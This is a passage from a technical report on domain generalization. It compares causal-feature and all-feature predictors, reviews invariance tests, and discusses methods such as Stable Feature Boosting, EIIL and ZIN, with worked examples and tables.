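which is the information that X_s adds about the label in that environment. Under partial invariance, a model trained elsewhere on X_c is still the best one for X_c, so this is the whole cost of dropping X_s. A model that keeps X_s and has learned P_train(Y|X) exceeds the lowest possible loss by

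average over x of Σ_y P_e(y|x) · log₂ [ P_e(y|x) / P_train(y|x) ]

Keeping X_s is better when the second number is smaller than the first. For the original Colored MNIST and a model trained where colour matches the label 90% of the time, the costs are:

| Colour matches label in the new environment | Cost of dropping colour (bits) | Cost of keeping colour (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.41 | 0 |
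| 80% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 2.05 |

Dropping the colour gives the lower worst-case loss (see the last row), but keeping it is better if the match rate is expected to stay above 80%. Under full invariance, keeping the colour does not increase the loss in any environment, provided that the model has learned P(Y|X).

### Sixteen tasks in which all features won

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), compared models with and without the non-causal features to find out which side of the trade-off matters more in practice. They used 16 tabular prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task divides naturally into environments, with at least one held out for testing. In the income task, for example, the environments are regions of the United States, and New England is the test region.

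They sorted the features using published research and, for the hospital tasks, a doctor's advice. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. The larger "arguably causal" set adds features that may both affect the label and be affected by it, and features that plausibly but not certainly affect it. For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

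Nastl and Hardt tuned a range of methods, from tree ensembles to neural networks, on each set of features and selected models by their accuracy in the training environments. Models using all features were the most accurate in both the training and the test environments in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features were likewise more accurate than those using only the causal features in all 16. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

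Dropping features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy between environments than models using only the causal ones. Accuracy fell less with the causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the majority label. In five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the test environment, although models using anti-causal features alone were sometimes extremely inaccurate there.

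Reddy and colleagues report that XGBoost's average accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all of the gain over causal features alone therefore came from features that may well be causes. In several tasks, the arguably causal set also includes almost every feature, such as 39 of 40 for sepsis and 42 of 46 for hospital readmission. The study is strong evidence against using only a short list of features that are clearly causes, but much weaker evidence that features with no causal effect on the label are valuable.

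Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in their sorting could explain the result. They removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. No subset significantly outperformed the full feature set, except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil answers a question correctly and the environments are schools. Every subset that did better there left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. This skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, and they could not explain why removing it helped. Schools may teach skills in different orders, so that the same skill is easy at one school and hard at another. The environment would then change how a cause affects the label, and dropping a *causal* feature could improve a model's predictions.

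Algorithms did not find better features than the experts. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks it was run on. The PC algorithm, another search method, listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which reverses the causal direction. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and four related methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

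As a possible explanation, Nastl and Hardt observe that the best classifier is the same in every environment if the environments are all reweighted versions of one another, with positive weights. As with selected data, this is true if the weights depend only on the input or if the input determines the label, but it can fail if the labels are noisy and the weights depend on them.

They conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data, but they do not claim to have refuted it. They say supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where these methods outperform the alternatives, and they mention a case where a causal method might do so. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death below that of other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these records would wrongly class asthma patients as safe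 to treat at home. Testing the model at any number of other hospitals with the same admission policy would not expose this error.

### Did the theory fail, or its assumption?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features labelled causal do not behave as the theory requires. For the three tasks with the largest gaps between models using causal features and models using all features, they examined the original study's plots of the Y|X shift associated with each feature. Many of the largest shifts were associated with supposedly causal features: place of birth and race for income, and age and certain disabilities for public health insurance. Many non-causal features showed almost no shift, so a model with all features could rely on stable signals that the causal model lacked.

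They attribute the unstable causes to misclassification or hidden confounders. But the plots do not prove either explanation, because they rate each feature separately, while partial invariance is a claim about all the direct causes together. As in the example of teachers' pay, the relation between income and one cause can change just because another cause becomes more common.

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which causal features do win. In a simplified version with one feature of each kind,

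y = x + s·r + noise

where x, r and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. They call x causal and r non-causal, and s is 1 in training. A model with both features learns ŷ = x + r, and a model with x alone learns ŷ = x. Their mean squared errors in a new environment are 1 + (1 − s)² and 1 + s². If s stays at 1, the errors are 1 and 2. If s becomes −1, they are 5 and 2. The model with both features is better until the effect of r has lost half of its strength.

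The simulation is an odd illustration of a non-causal feature because, as written, r is a cause of y whose effect reverses. It still correctly shows that using x alone works better when the relation between r and the label changes enough. It does not show that such changes happen in the 16 tasks, and according to the reply they mostly don't.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt establish that, on these datasets, dropping features that are not certain to be causes lowers accuracy and does not make it more stable. Machlanski and colleagues plausibly attribute this to causal status being a poor guide to stability. They did not test whether a model using features selected for stability beats one using all features, so the original study's practical advice stands. Their reply does, however, undermine any inference from these results to data where partial invariance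 holds and the spurious features shift strongly.

### How large a shift has to be

A feature that is not a cause may still be worth keeping for good. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer, of which one symptom looks different on different skin tones. In their equations, every noise term is independent with variance 1:

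Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
X₃ = Y + noise
X₄ = Y + noise

In the new environment, the averages of X₁ and X₂ rise by t because the causes become more common. X₃ also gets an extra t that has nothing to do with Y. The way Y produces X₄ does not change.

The sum X₁ + X₂, the symptom X₃ and the symptom X₄ are three estimates of Y with independent errors of variance 1. The best linear prediction in training is their average, which has a mean squared error of 1/3. In the new environment, the rise in X₁ and X₂ causes no bias, because Y rises with them. But X₃ is too high by t, which makes the average too high by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the mean squared error. Without X₃, the average of the other two estimates has a mean squared error of 1/2 for any t. Using the causes alone gives a mean squared error of 1.

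| Shift t | All features | Without X₃ | Causes only | X₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 11.00 |

Using all the features is best until t² = 1.5, or t ≈ 1.22, slightly more than the standard deviation of the noise. It beats using the causes alone until t ≈ 2.45. Dropping only the unstable symptom, X₃, gives half the squared error of dropping both symptoms. In this report's terms, X₄ belongs to X_c because its relation to the label is fixed, and only X₃ is spurious.

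The last column shows how an incomplete list of causes can hurt prediction. Suppose that only the average of X₁ differs between the training environments. Invariant causal prediction then reports X₁ alone, because every set that contains X₁ passes its test. A model with only X₁ cannot account for the rise in X₂, so its error is 2 + t², which is higher at every t than the error with all features. Using only a cautious list of true causes can therefore be less accurate and less safe than using every feature, which may partly explain the results on the 16 tabular tasks.

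### Relearning the spurious features without labels

A model needs to drop X₃ or the colour of a digit only if it cannot learn how the feature behaves in the new environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes Stable Feature Boosting, which relearns this behaviour from unlabelled data. In training, the method learns a set of stable features, a set of unstable ones, and a classifier that uses only the stable features. One penalty (IRM in the experiments) encourages stability, and another encourages the two sets to be independent given the label.

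In a new environment, the method works as follows:

1. The stable classifier gives each unlabelled example a probability for label 1, which serves as a provisional label.
2. A second classifier learns to predict these provisional labels from the unstable features.
3. A correction removes the bias that comes from errors in the provisional labels.
4. A formula combines the stable and the corrected unstable predictions.

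The test environment of Colored MNIST shows why this can work. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, and colour only 10%. Among red pictures, 30% have the shape of class 1. Pictures with that shape get a provisional label of 0.75 and the rest get 0.25, so the average for red pictures is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40. The true share of label 1 among red pictures is 0.10, so red predicts label 0 much more strongly than it would if the provisional labels were correct.

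For the correction, let ε₁ be the probability that a label drawn at random from the stable classifier's probabilities is 1 when the true label is 1, and define ε₀ in the same way for label 0. Here both are 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The method can estimate them without true labels because the stable classifier's probabilities are correct on average. Writing Ŷ for the drawn label, the correction is

P(Y = 1 | X_s) = [ P(Ŷ = 1 | X_s) + ε₀ − 1 ] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

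For red pictures, this gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.10, which is exactly right. The last step multiplies odds:

odds of Y = 1 given both = (odds given X_c) × (odds given X_s) / (overall odds)

For a red 7, the odds are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, a probability of 0.25. For a green 7, they are 3 × 9 = 27, a probability of 0.96. The model has learned that the colours are reversed, and its accuracy rises from 75% to 90%.

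The theorem behind the method has three conditions. P(Y|X_c) must be the same in the new environment, which is partial invariance. X_c must carry some information about the label there. X_c and X_s must be independent given the label and the environment. With enough unlabelled data, the combined classifier then converges to the best possible one, even if the stable classifier is barely better than chance. But a weak stable classifier makes the divisor ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 small, so sampling errors grow and the method needs more data.

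The independence condition is essential. Suppose X_c and X_s are independent coin flips. In one world, the label is 1 only when both are 1. In another, it is 1 only when X_c is 1 and X_s is 0. The unlabelled data and P(Y|X_c) are identical in both worlds, so no method could tell from them whether X_s = 1 makes the label more or less likely to be 1.

Graph (a) satisfies the condition because X_c and X_s are independent given the label, but graph (b) violates it because X_c affects X_s directly. In the version of Colored MNIST where colour follows shape 90% of the time, the average provisional label of red pictures is 0.70. The correction turns this into 1.3, which the method clips to 1. The combined model would then always follow the colour and be right 70% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone. The independence penalty in training should prevent the method from using such a colour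 feature, but if the penalty fails, relearning the redundant feature lowers accuracy.

The experiments gave these test accuracies:

| Test data | ERM | IRM | Boosting, before adaptation | Boosting, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, condition holds | 9.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Simulated, condition violated | 11.6% | 69.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 27.9% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
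| PACS, photographs | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| PACS, sketches | 65.4% | 65.6% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

The method comes close to the 90% optimum on the artificial data, even in one case where its independence condition is false. The gains are modest on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. On sketches, two thirds of the improvement over ERM was already present before adaptation. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, all methods did about equally well once tuned. The results show that relearning works when a strong shortcut reverses, but they don't show that such shortcuts are common.

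### Choosing features for each environment

Stable Feature Boosting needs a stable classifier to start from, and hidden causes can make one impossible. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study this situation. In their main example, C₁ and C₂ are causes of the label, but nobody observes C₁. A third variable, X, is not a cause but carries information about C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
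X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

All the independent terms have variance 1. A laboratory measurement can play the part of X when it reflects a bodily state that no one measures directly. Without any shift in training, the best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂, and the best prediction from both is 1.5·C₂ + 0.5·X. Their mean squared errors in new environments are:

| Change in the new environment | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
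|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in C₁, variance 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

When C₁ shifts, using the observed cause alone is riskier than keeping X. Partial invariance fails for C₂ in the second and fourth rows, so dropping X loses information without making the model safer. This fits the larger drops in accuracy that Nastl and Hardt found with causal features. Dropping X helps only when X itself becomes unreliable, which happens with added noise once the noise variance exceeds 2.

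Zuo and Wang's method is meant to recognize such cases from unlabelled data. It fits one predictor for each subset of features on the pooled training data, and records each predictor's error in every training environment. It then learns a rule that uses summaries of the features, such as their standard deviations and correlations, to select a subset. In a new environment, it computes these summaries and applies the rule. The method can be used without knowing which features are causes, but it requires training environments in which the proxy sometimes fails.

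No such rule can get both of the last two rows of the table right. Extra noise in X and extra noise in C₁ both raise the variance of X by 4 and change nothing else in the observed features. The unlabelled data look the same in both cases, but the model should drop X in one and keep it in the other. Telling the cases apart requires labels or outside knowledge about the likely shift.

On real data, Zuo and Wang's method improved only slightly on ordinary regression. They predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. The mean squared error was 33.8 with their method and 35.1 with ordinary regression on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set, so it predicted a constant, with an error of 47.4. A more flexible model that adjusts every coefficient to the day's weather summary had the lowest error,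 30.4.

That flexibility can cause large errors when the model extrapolates. For census incomes, the two adaptive methods had errors of 0.614 and 0.613, against 0.617 for ordinary regression. With a simpler, fixed summary of each state, the flexible model's error rose to 1.18, mainly because its error for Alaska was 24. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, so the model extrapolated its coefficients. Selecting among fixed predictors limits such errors.

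### What a few labels add

Labels from the new environment can answer questions that unlabelled data cannot, and Kostin and colleagues study how many labels are needed. Their procedure uses the plentiful old data to train one linear model for each candidate set of features. It discards models that differ too much from a model fitted to the new labels alone, which prevents the result from being much worse than if the old data were ignored. It then combines the remaining models, discards those far from the combination, and repeats.

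The number of new labels needed depends on Δ, the gap in error between the good and the bad candidates. With enough old data, about log(number of candidates)/Δ new labels are enough, plus a minimum that grows with the number of features. For two candidates, provably no algorithm can reliably choose the better one with far fewer than 1/Δ labels. In the example with two causes and two symptoms, the gap in error between using all features and leaving out X₃ is 0.056 at t = 1 and 0.83 at t = 3. The choice at t = 1 therefore takes about 15 times as many labels as at t = 3, but choosing wrong at t = 1 adds only 0.056 to the error.

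In simulations with eight labels, the procedure kept all features for small shifts and came close to the best invariant model for large ones. With four labels, it did noticeably worse at medium shifts, especially when it had many candidates to choose from. Knowing the causal graph helped most at medium shifts, where four labels were too few to rule out the unstable models. At the largest shifts, the procedure did just as well without causal knowledge, starting from all 16 subsets, because the bad models were easy to spot. Kostin and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts, which is true in comparison with a model that ignores the shift.

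Their test on gene activity also started without causal knowledge, because invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of the nine predictor genes. The likely reason is that many unobserved variables affect the system. They therefore had to use all 512 subsets as candidates.

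## Whether data can show which assumption holds

Knowing how the labels were made suggests which assumption to expect. If the features have names and we have labelled data from several environments, we can also test the assumptions, because each one is a statement of conditional independence. To test full invariance, we check whether the label Y depends on the environment E given all the features. To test partial invariance, we check whether Y depends on E given only the proposed causal features, X_c, so the result applies only to that choice of X_c.

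In this table, a test passes if it finds no dependence.

| Full-invariance test | Partial-invariance test | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | X_s is redundant, or its distribution given X_c did not change |
| fails | passes | only partial invariance holds |
| passes | fails | a cause of the label is missing from X_c |
| fails | fails | both assumptions fail for this X_c |

When both tests pass, we can compare the distribution of X_s given X_c between environments. If it differs, X_s is probably redundant. If it is the same, we cannot infer from the data what would happen if it changed.

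When both tests fail, another choice of X_c may still pass. Suppose the features are two causes of the label and one effect of it, and X_c contains only one of the causes. The effect can make the full-invariance test fail, and the missing cause can make the other test fail, although an X_c containing both causes would pass it. Invariant causal prediction automates the search for X_c by testing every subset of the features. If no subset passes, a hidden cause or a change in the label's definition is a likely explanation.

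As an example of a missing cause, suppose researchers want to predict which patients will return to hospital. They take severity of illness as the causal feature and living alone as spurious. These are invented counts for severely ill patients at two hospitals:

| | Hospital A: patients | Hospital A: returned | Hospital B: patients | Hospital B: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 400 | 200 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
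| Living with others | 600 | 120 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 320 (32%) | 1,000 | 260 (26%) |

Given both severity and living alone, the hospitals have identical rates, so the data pass the full-invariance test. Given only severity, the rates are 32% and 26%. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so the data fail the partial-invariance test. Living alone therefore belongs in X_c, either as a cause or as a stand-in for an unrecorded cause such as poverty.

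With a tenth as many patients, a gap of six points would arise by chance about a third of the time. The test would then pass, and the researchers would not notice the missing cause. With millions of patients, a test can fail because of a difference too small to matter, so it helps to measure the size of the change as well. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, do this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are the same. It splits into two parts:

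D(X, Y) = D(X) + D(Y|X)

A classifier trained to predict which dataset an example came from, using its features and label, gives an estimate of D(X, Y). A second classifier, trained only on the features, gives an estimate of D(X). Subtracting D(X) from D(X, Y) gives D(Y|X), the size of the violation of full invariance.

### Continuous features, images and text

Comparing counts works when the features have few possible values. With a continuous feature such as blood pressure, almost no patients share the exact same value, so there are no groups of identical patients to compare.

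*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves that, for continuous variables, no test can avoid this difficulty without assumptions about the distributions. If a test compares P(Y|X) between two datasets and its false-alarm rate is at most 5% for all distributions, its chance of detecting a real difference is also at most 5%, however large the difference. An example in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why. Two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. They are independent given the third variable, but they will seem dependent to anyone who does not know to look at that digit. A useful test must therefore rule out such cases, usually by assuming that similar inputs have similar label probabilities.

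Even under that assumption, the test has to separate a change in P(Y|X) from a change in P(X). *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) notes that an ordinary comparison of two datasets may find a difference only because their inputs differ. Lee and colleagues develop one remedy, which weights one dataset so that its inputs are distributed like the other's. Many tests instead predict the label from the inputs and look for a pattern in the prediction errors. Inaccurate predictions can cause false alarms in these tests, according to He and colleagues. For example, if a model fits older patients badly and one hospital has more of them, the errors will differ between hospitals even if P(Y|X) does not.

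Patel measured how often this goes wrong in simulations with ten features, five environments and a sample size of 2,000. Each test was supposed to have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The ranges cover three kinds of relationship between the causes and the label.

| Test design | False alarms | Detects a missing cause | Detects an added effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare examples with similar predicted labels | 24–50% | 98% | 81% |
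| Generalised covariance measure | 97–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flexible model, no grouping | 2–16% | 100% | 86% |
| Flexible model, compare examples with similar features | 6–9% | 100% | 28% |

The last column matters most for full invariance because full invariance fails in graph (a) when an effect of the label is added to the label's causes. The test with the steadiest false-alarm rate missed this failure in 72% of runs, so passing the full-invariance test can be weak evidence that the assumption holds.

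The generalised covariance measure compares the errors from predicting the label with the errors from predicting the environment. When environments differ strongly, the features nearly determine the environment, so there are almost no errors in predicting it. Patel notes that large differences between environments make these tests informative but also hard to calibrate.

This problem is often worse for images, which may identify the environment completely. The method of Maia Polo and colleagues works on images and text, but it controls the false-alarm rate for P(Y|X) only approximately. It draws artificial labels from an estimate of P(Y|X) to calculate how large the measured change could be by chance, and errors in that estimate can raise the false-alarm rate.

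With images and text, a model also has to learn X_c before anyone can test it. IRM trains a representation to satisfy roughly the condition that the partial-invariance test checks, so testing the result on the same environments is not an independent check. Researchers can hold out one labelled environment for the test. Even then, a representation that discards all information about the input can pass, so they must also check that it predicts well.

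### What the environments have to reveal

A feature can pass the full-invariance test in every training environment and still fail in a new one. If all the training hospitals use portable scanners mainly for their sickest patients, the mark these scanners leave on images predicts pneumonia equally well in each, so it passes the test. But the mark no longer predicts pneumonia at a new hospital that uses the scanners for a random selection of patients.

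Patel works out what the training environments must reveal to prevent this, assuming that the features include all the direct causes, there is no hidden confounding, and no environment changes the equation for Y. There are two conditions:

- every set of features that contains a descendant of the label must give a different P(Y | set) in at least two environments;
- so must every set that lacks a direct cause.

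Under these conditions, a set of features passes exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label and none of the label's descendants. The set of all features contains every direct cause, so it passes exactly when no feature is a descendant of the label. The full-invariance test is therefore a test for anti-causal features. X_c can pass the partial-invariance test even if some of its features are not causes, but these extra features do no harm because they add no information about the label once the causes are known.

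Each condition can fail on its own. The scanner example violates the condition about descendants. The condition about causes can fail even when every cause shifts, if the label's response levels off. A large shift in one cause may push the response into that flat range, where changes in the other causes have no effect, so leaving them out makes no detectable difference.

In simulations with eight features, three of them causes, Patel's test accepted the true set of causes every time. But finding the smallest invariant set also requires rejecting all the smaller sets, and the test did this in only 38% of runs with 500 samples and 88% with 2,000. With 1,000 features and four causes, the method found exactly the right set in none of the runs with 250 samples and in 38% of those with 2,000. Each setting had only eight runs, so these rates are rough. All the data was artificial, and Patel reports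 that attempts to build a benchmark from real data lost calibration.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* asks how different the environments need to be. It defines a separation γ, which is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average of any spurious feature, among examples with the same causal features. In a linear model where the label affects the spurious features, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

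k(d − k) / (m · γ²)

where d is the number of features, k the number of invariant ones and m the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed. If the label affects the spurious features in the same way in every environment, no amount of data is enough.

A large γ does not guarantee success, because it may come from a single feature. If photographers in two countries with very different landscapes all photograph cows at noon and camels at dusk, the data won't be enough to identify lighting as a shortcut. The paper's theorem therefore adds the condition from section two that the differences span every spurious direction. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 if four of 20 features are invariant.

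This requirement is sufficient but not always necessary. The paper's simulations used 20 features, four of them invariant, and by default only four environments. The accuracy of feature selection rose from 20%, which is no better than choosing at random, to 100% as γ rose from 0.1 to 0.6. Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy from 70% to 100%.

The evidence from real images is harder to interpret. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 82% in the "low diversity" setting to 90% in the "high diversity" one, while ERM's rose from 76% to 89%. ERM also gained more than IRM on Waterbirds. The high-diversity setting was created by weakening the spurious correlation, which makes the task easier for any method, so these results do not isolate the benefit of varied environments.

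The paper suggests computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment. If these correlations hardly vary, data from a new kind of environment is probably more useful than more data from the old ones. Even with varied environments, the search over feature subsets may still be hard. In simulations designed to be difficult, trying every subset needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method. The paper also proves that, if a related problem is as hard as assumed, some problems have no fast solution even with enough data.

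### Data without environment labels

Many datasets do not record which environment each example came from, so neither test is possible. Lin and colleagues show that the missing labels cannot, in general, be recovered from the features and the label alone. Their example, which section two used to show how pooling hides the invariant feature, becomes clearer in counts. Suppose we have 10,000 coloured digits and know only whether each one's shape and colour match its label. We can divide the same pictures into two environments of 5,000 in two ways:

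| | All pictures | Shape causal: E = 1 | Shape causal: E = 2 | Colour causal: E = 1 | Colour causal: E = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 6,375 | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 |
| Only shape matches | 1,125 | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 |
| Only colour matches | 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 |
| Neither matches | 375 | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 |
| *Shape matches* | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
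| *Colour matches* | 85% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

In one division, shape has a fixed relation to the label and colour does not, while in the other the roles are reversed. Both divisions add up to the same totals, so a larger sample would not distinguish them. Lin and colleagues similarly prove that, in their setting, the same data could always have come from another process in which some of the spurious features are invariant.

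Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to get round the missing labels with a method called EIIL. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Divide the training examples into two groups so that the reference model's predictions violate invariance as much as possible.
3. Train a new model with IRM or a similar method, treating the groups as environments.

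If the reference model uses only colour, a good division puts the pictures whose colour matches their label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly for every picture in the first group and none in the second, so its reliability differs more between these groups than between the original environments. On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the true environments. On Waterbirds, EIIL reached 78.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 60.3% for ERM.

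EIIL works only if the reference model has learned the spurious feature. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST below 10%, shape became the better predictor. ERM then learned shape, and EIIL failed because it treated shape as the feature to avoid. Lin and colleagues obtained the same failure by making colour the causal feature. In both of their versions, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in the test, and accuracy was:

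| Method | Environment labels | Shape causal | Colour causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both. EIIL does not use these labels and instead assumes that whatever ERM learns most easily is spurious.

### When inferred groups are good enough

Even if that assumption is true, the groups may be unsuitable. Chen and colleagues give two criteria that the groups must meet in graphs where the label affects the spurious features.

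The first, falsity exposure, requires every informative part of the spurious features to have a relation to the label that varies between groups. Suppose colour matches the label 90% of the time, a small black patch matches it 70% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. Splitting the pictures by whether colour matches the label makes colour's relation to the label differ between the two groups. But the patch still matches 70% of the time in both, so it looks as invariant as the digit's shape, and an invariant learner will use it.

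The other criterion, label balance, requires the same label proportions in every group, which EIIL's objective does not ensure. Creager and colleagues note that one way to violate invariance as much as possible is to put all examples with one label in one group and the rest in the other. No feature could then have the same relation to the label in both groups unless it fully determined the label. EIIL also produced the badly unbalanced groups of MNLI sentence pairs described earlier.

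Chen and colleagues' own method, SCILL, starts from a reference model meant to use only spurious features. It divides the examples by the model's prediction until, within each group, the prediction is no longer clearly related to the label. It then weights the examples to balance the labels. They tested each part separately by training on MNLI and measuring accuracy on HANS, where word overlap no longer predicts entailment:

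| Groups | Labels not balanced | Labels balanced |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| SCILL | 64.3% | 69.1% |

ERM reached 64.9% accuracy, so only SCILL's groups combined with balanced labels clearly improved on it. This supports the claim that both criteria matter. It is weaker evidence for using inferred groups at all, since two methods that adjusted training directly with the same reference model reached 69.2% and 69.1%. The reference model's inputs were also handcrafted measures of word overlap and similarity, so the researchers had already supplied the crucial knowledge of what was spurious.

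Lin and colleagues propose using side information instead, such as the year or place in which each example originated. Their method, ZIN, learns to group examples by this information, written Z, so that spurious features become as unstable as possible. It has two main requirements. Every spurious feature must have an unstable relation to the label under some grouping by Z, and the label must satisfy

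Y ⊥ Z | X_c

This is partial invariance with Z in place of E, so the method assumes partial invariance and cannot test it. Z must be neither a direct cause nor an effect of the label.

For house prices, Lin and colleagues trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950, used the year of construction as Z, and tested on newer houses. ZIN's mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with decades as environments. In another experiment, they trained models on satellite data from outside Africa and tested how well they recognized types of land cover in Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with ERM, 66.1% with ZIN using location, and 62.5% with ZIN using climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to a violation of the condition above, because climate itself helps predict land cover.
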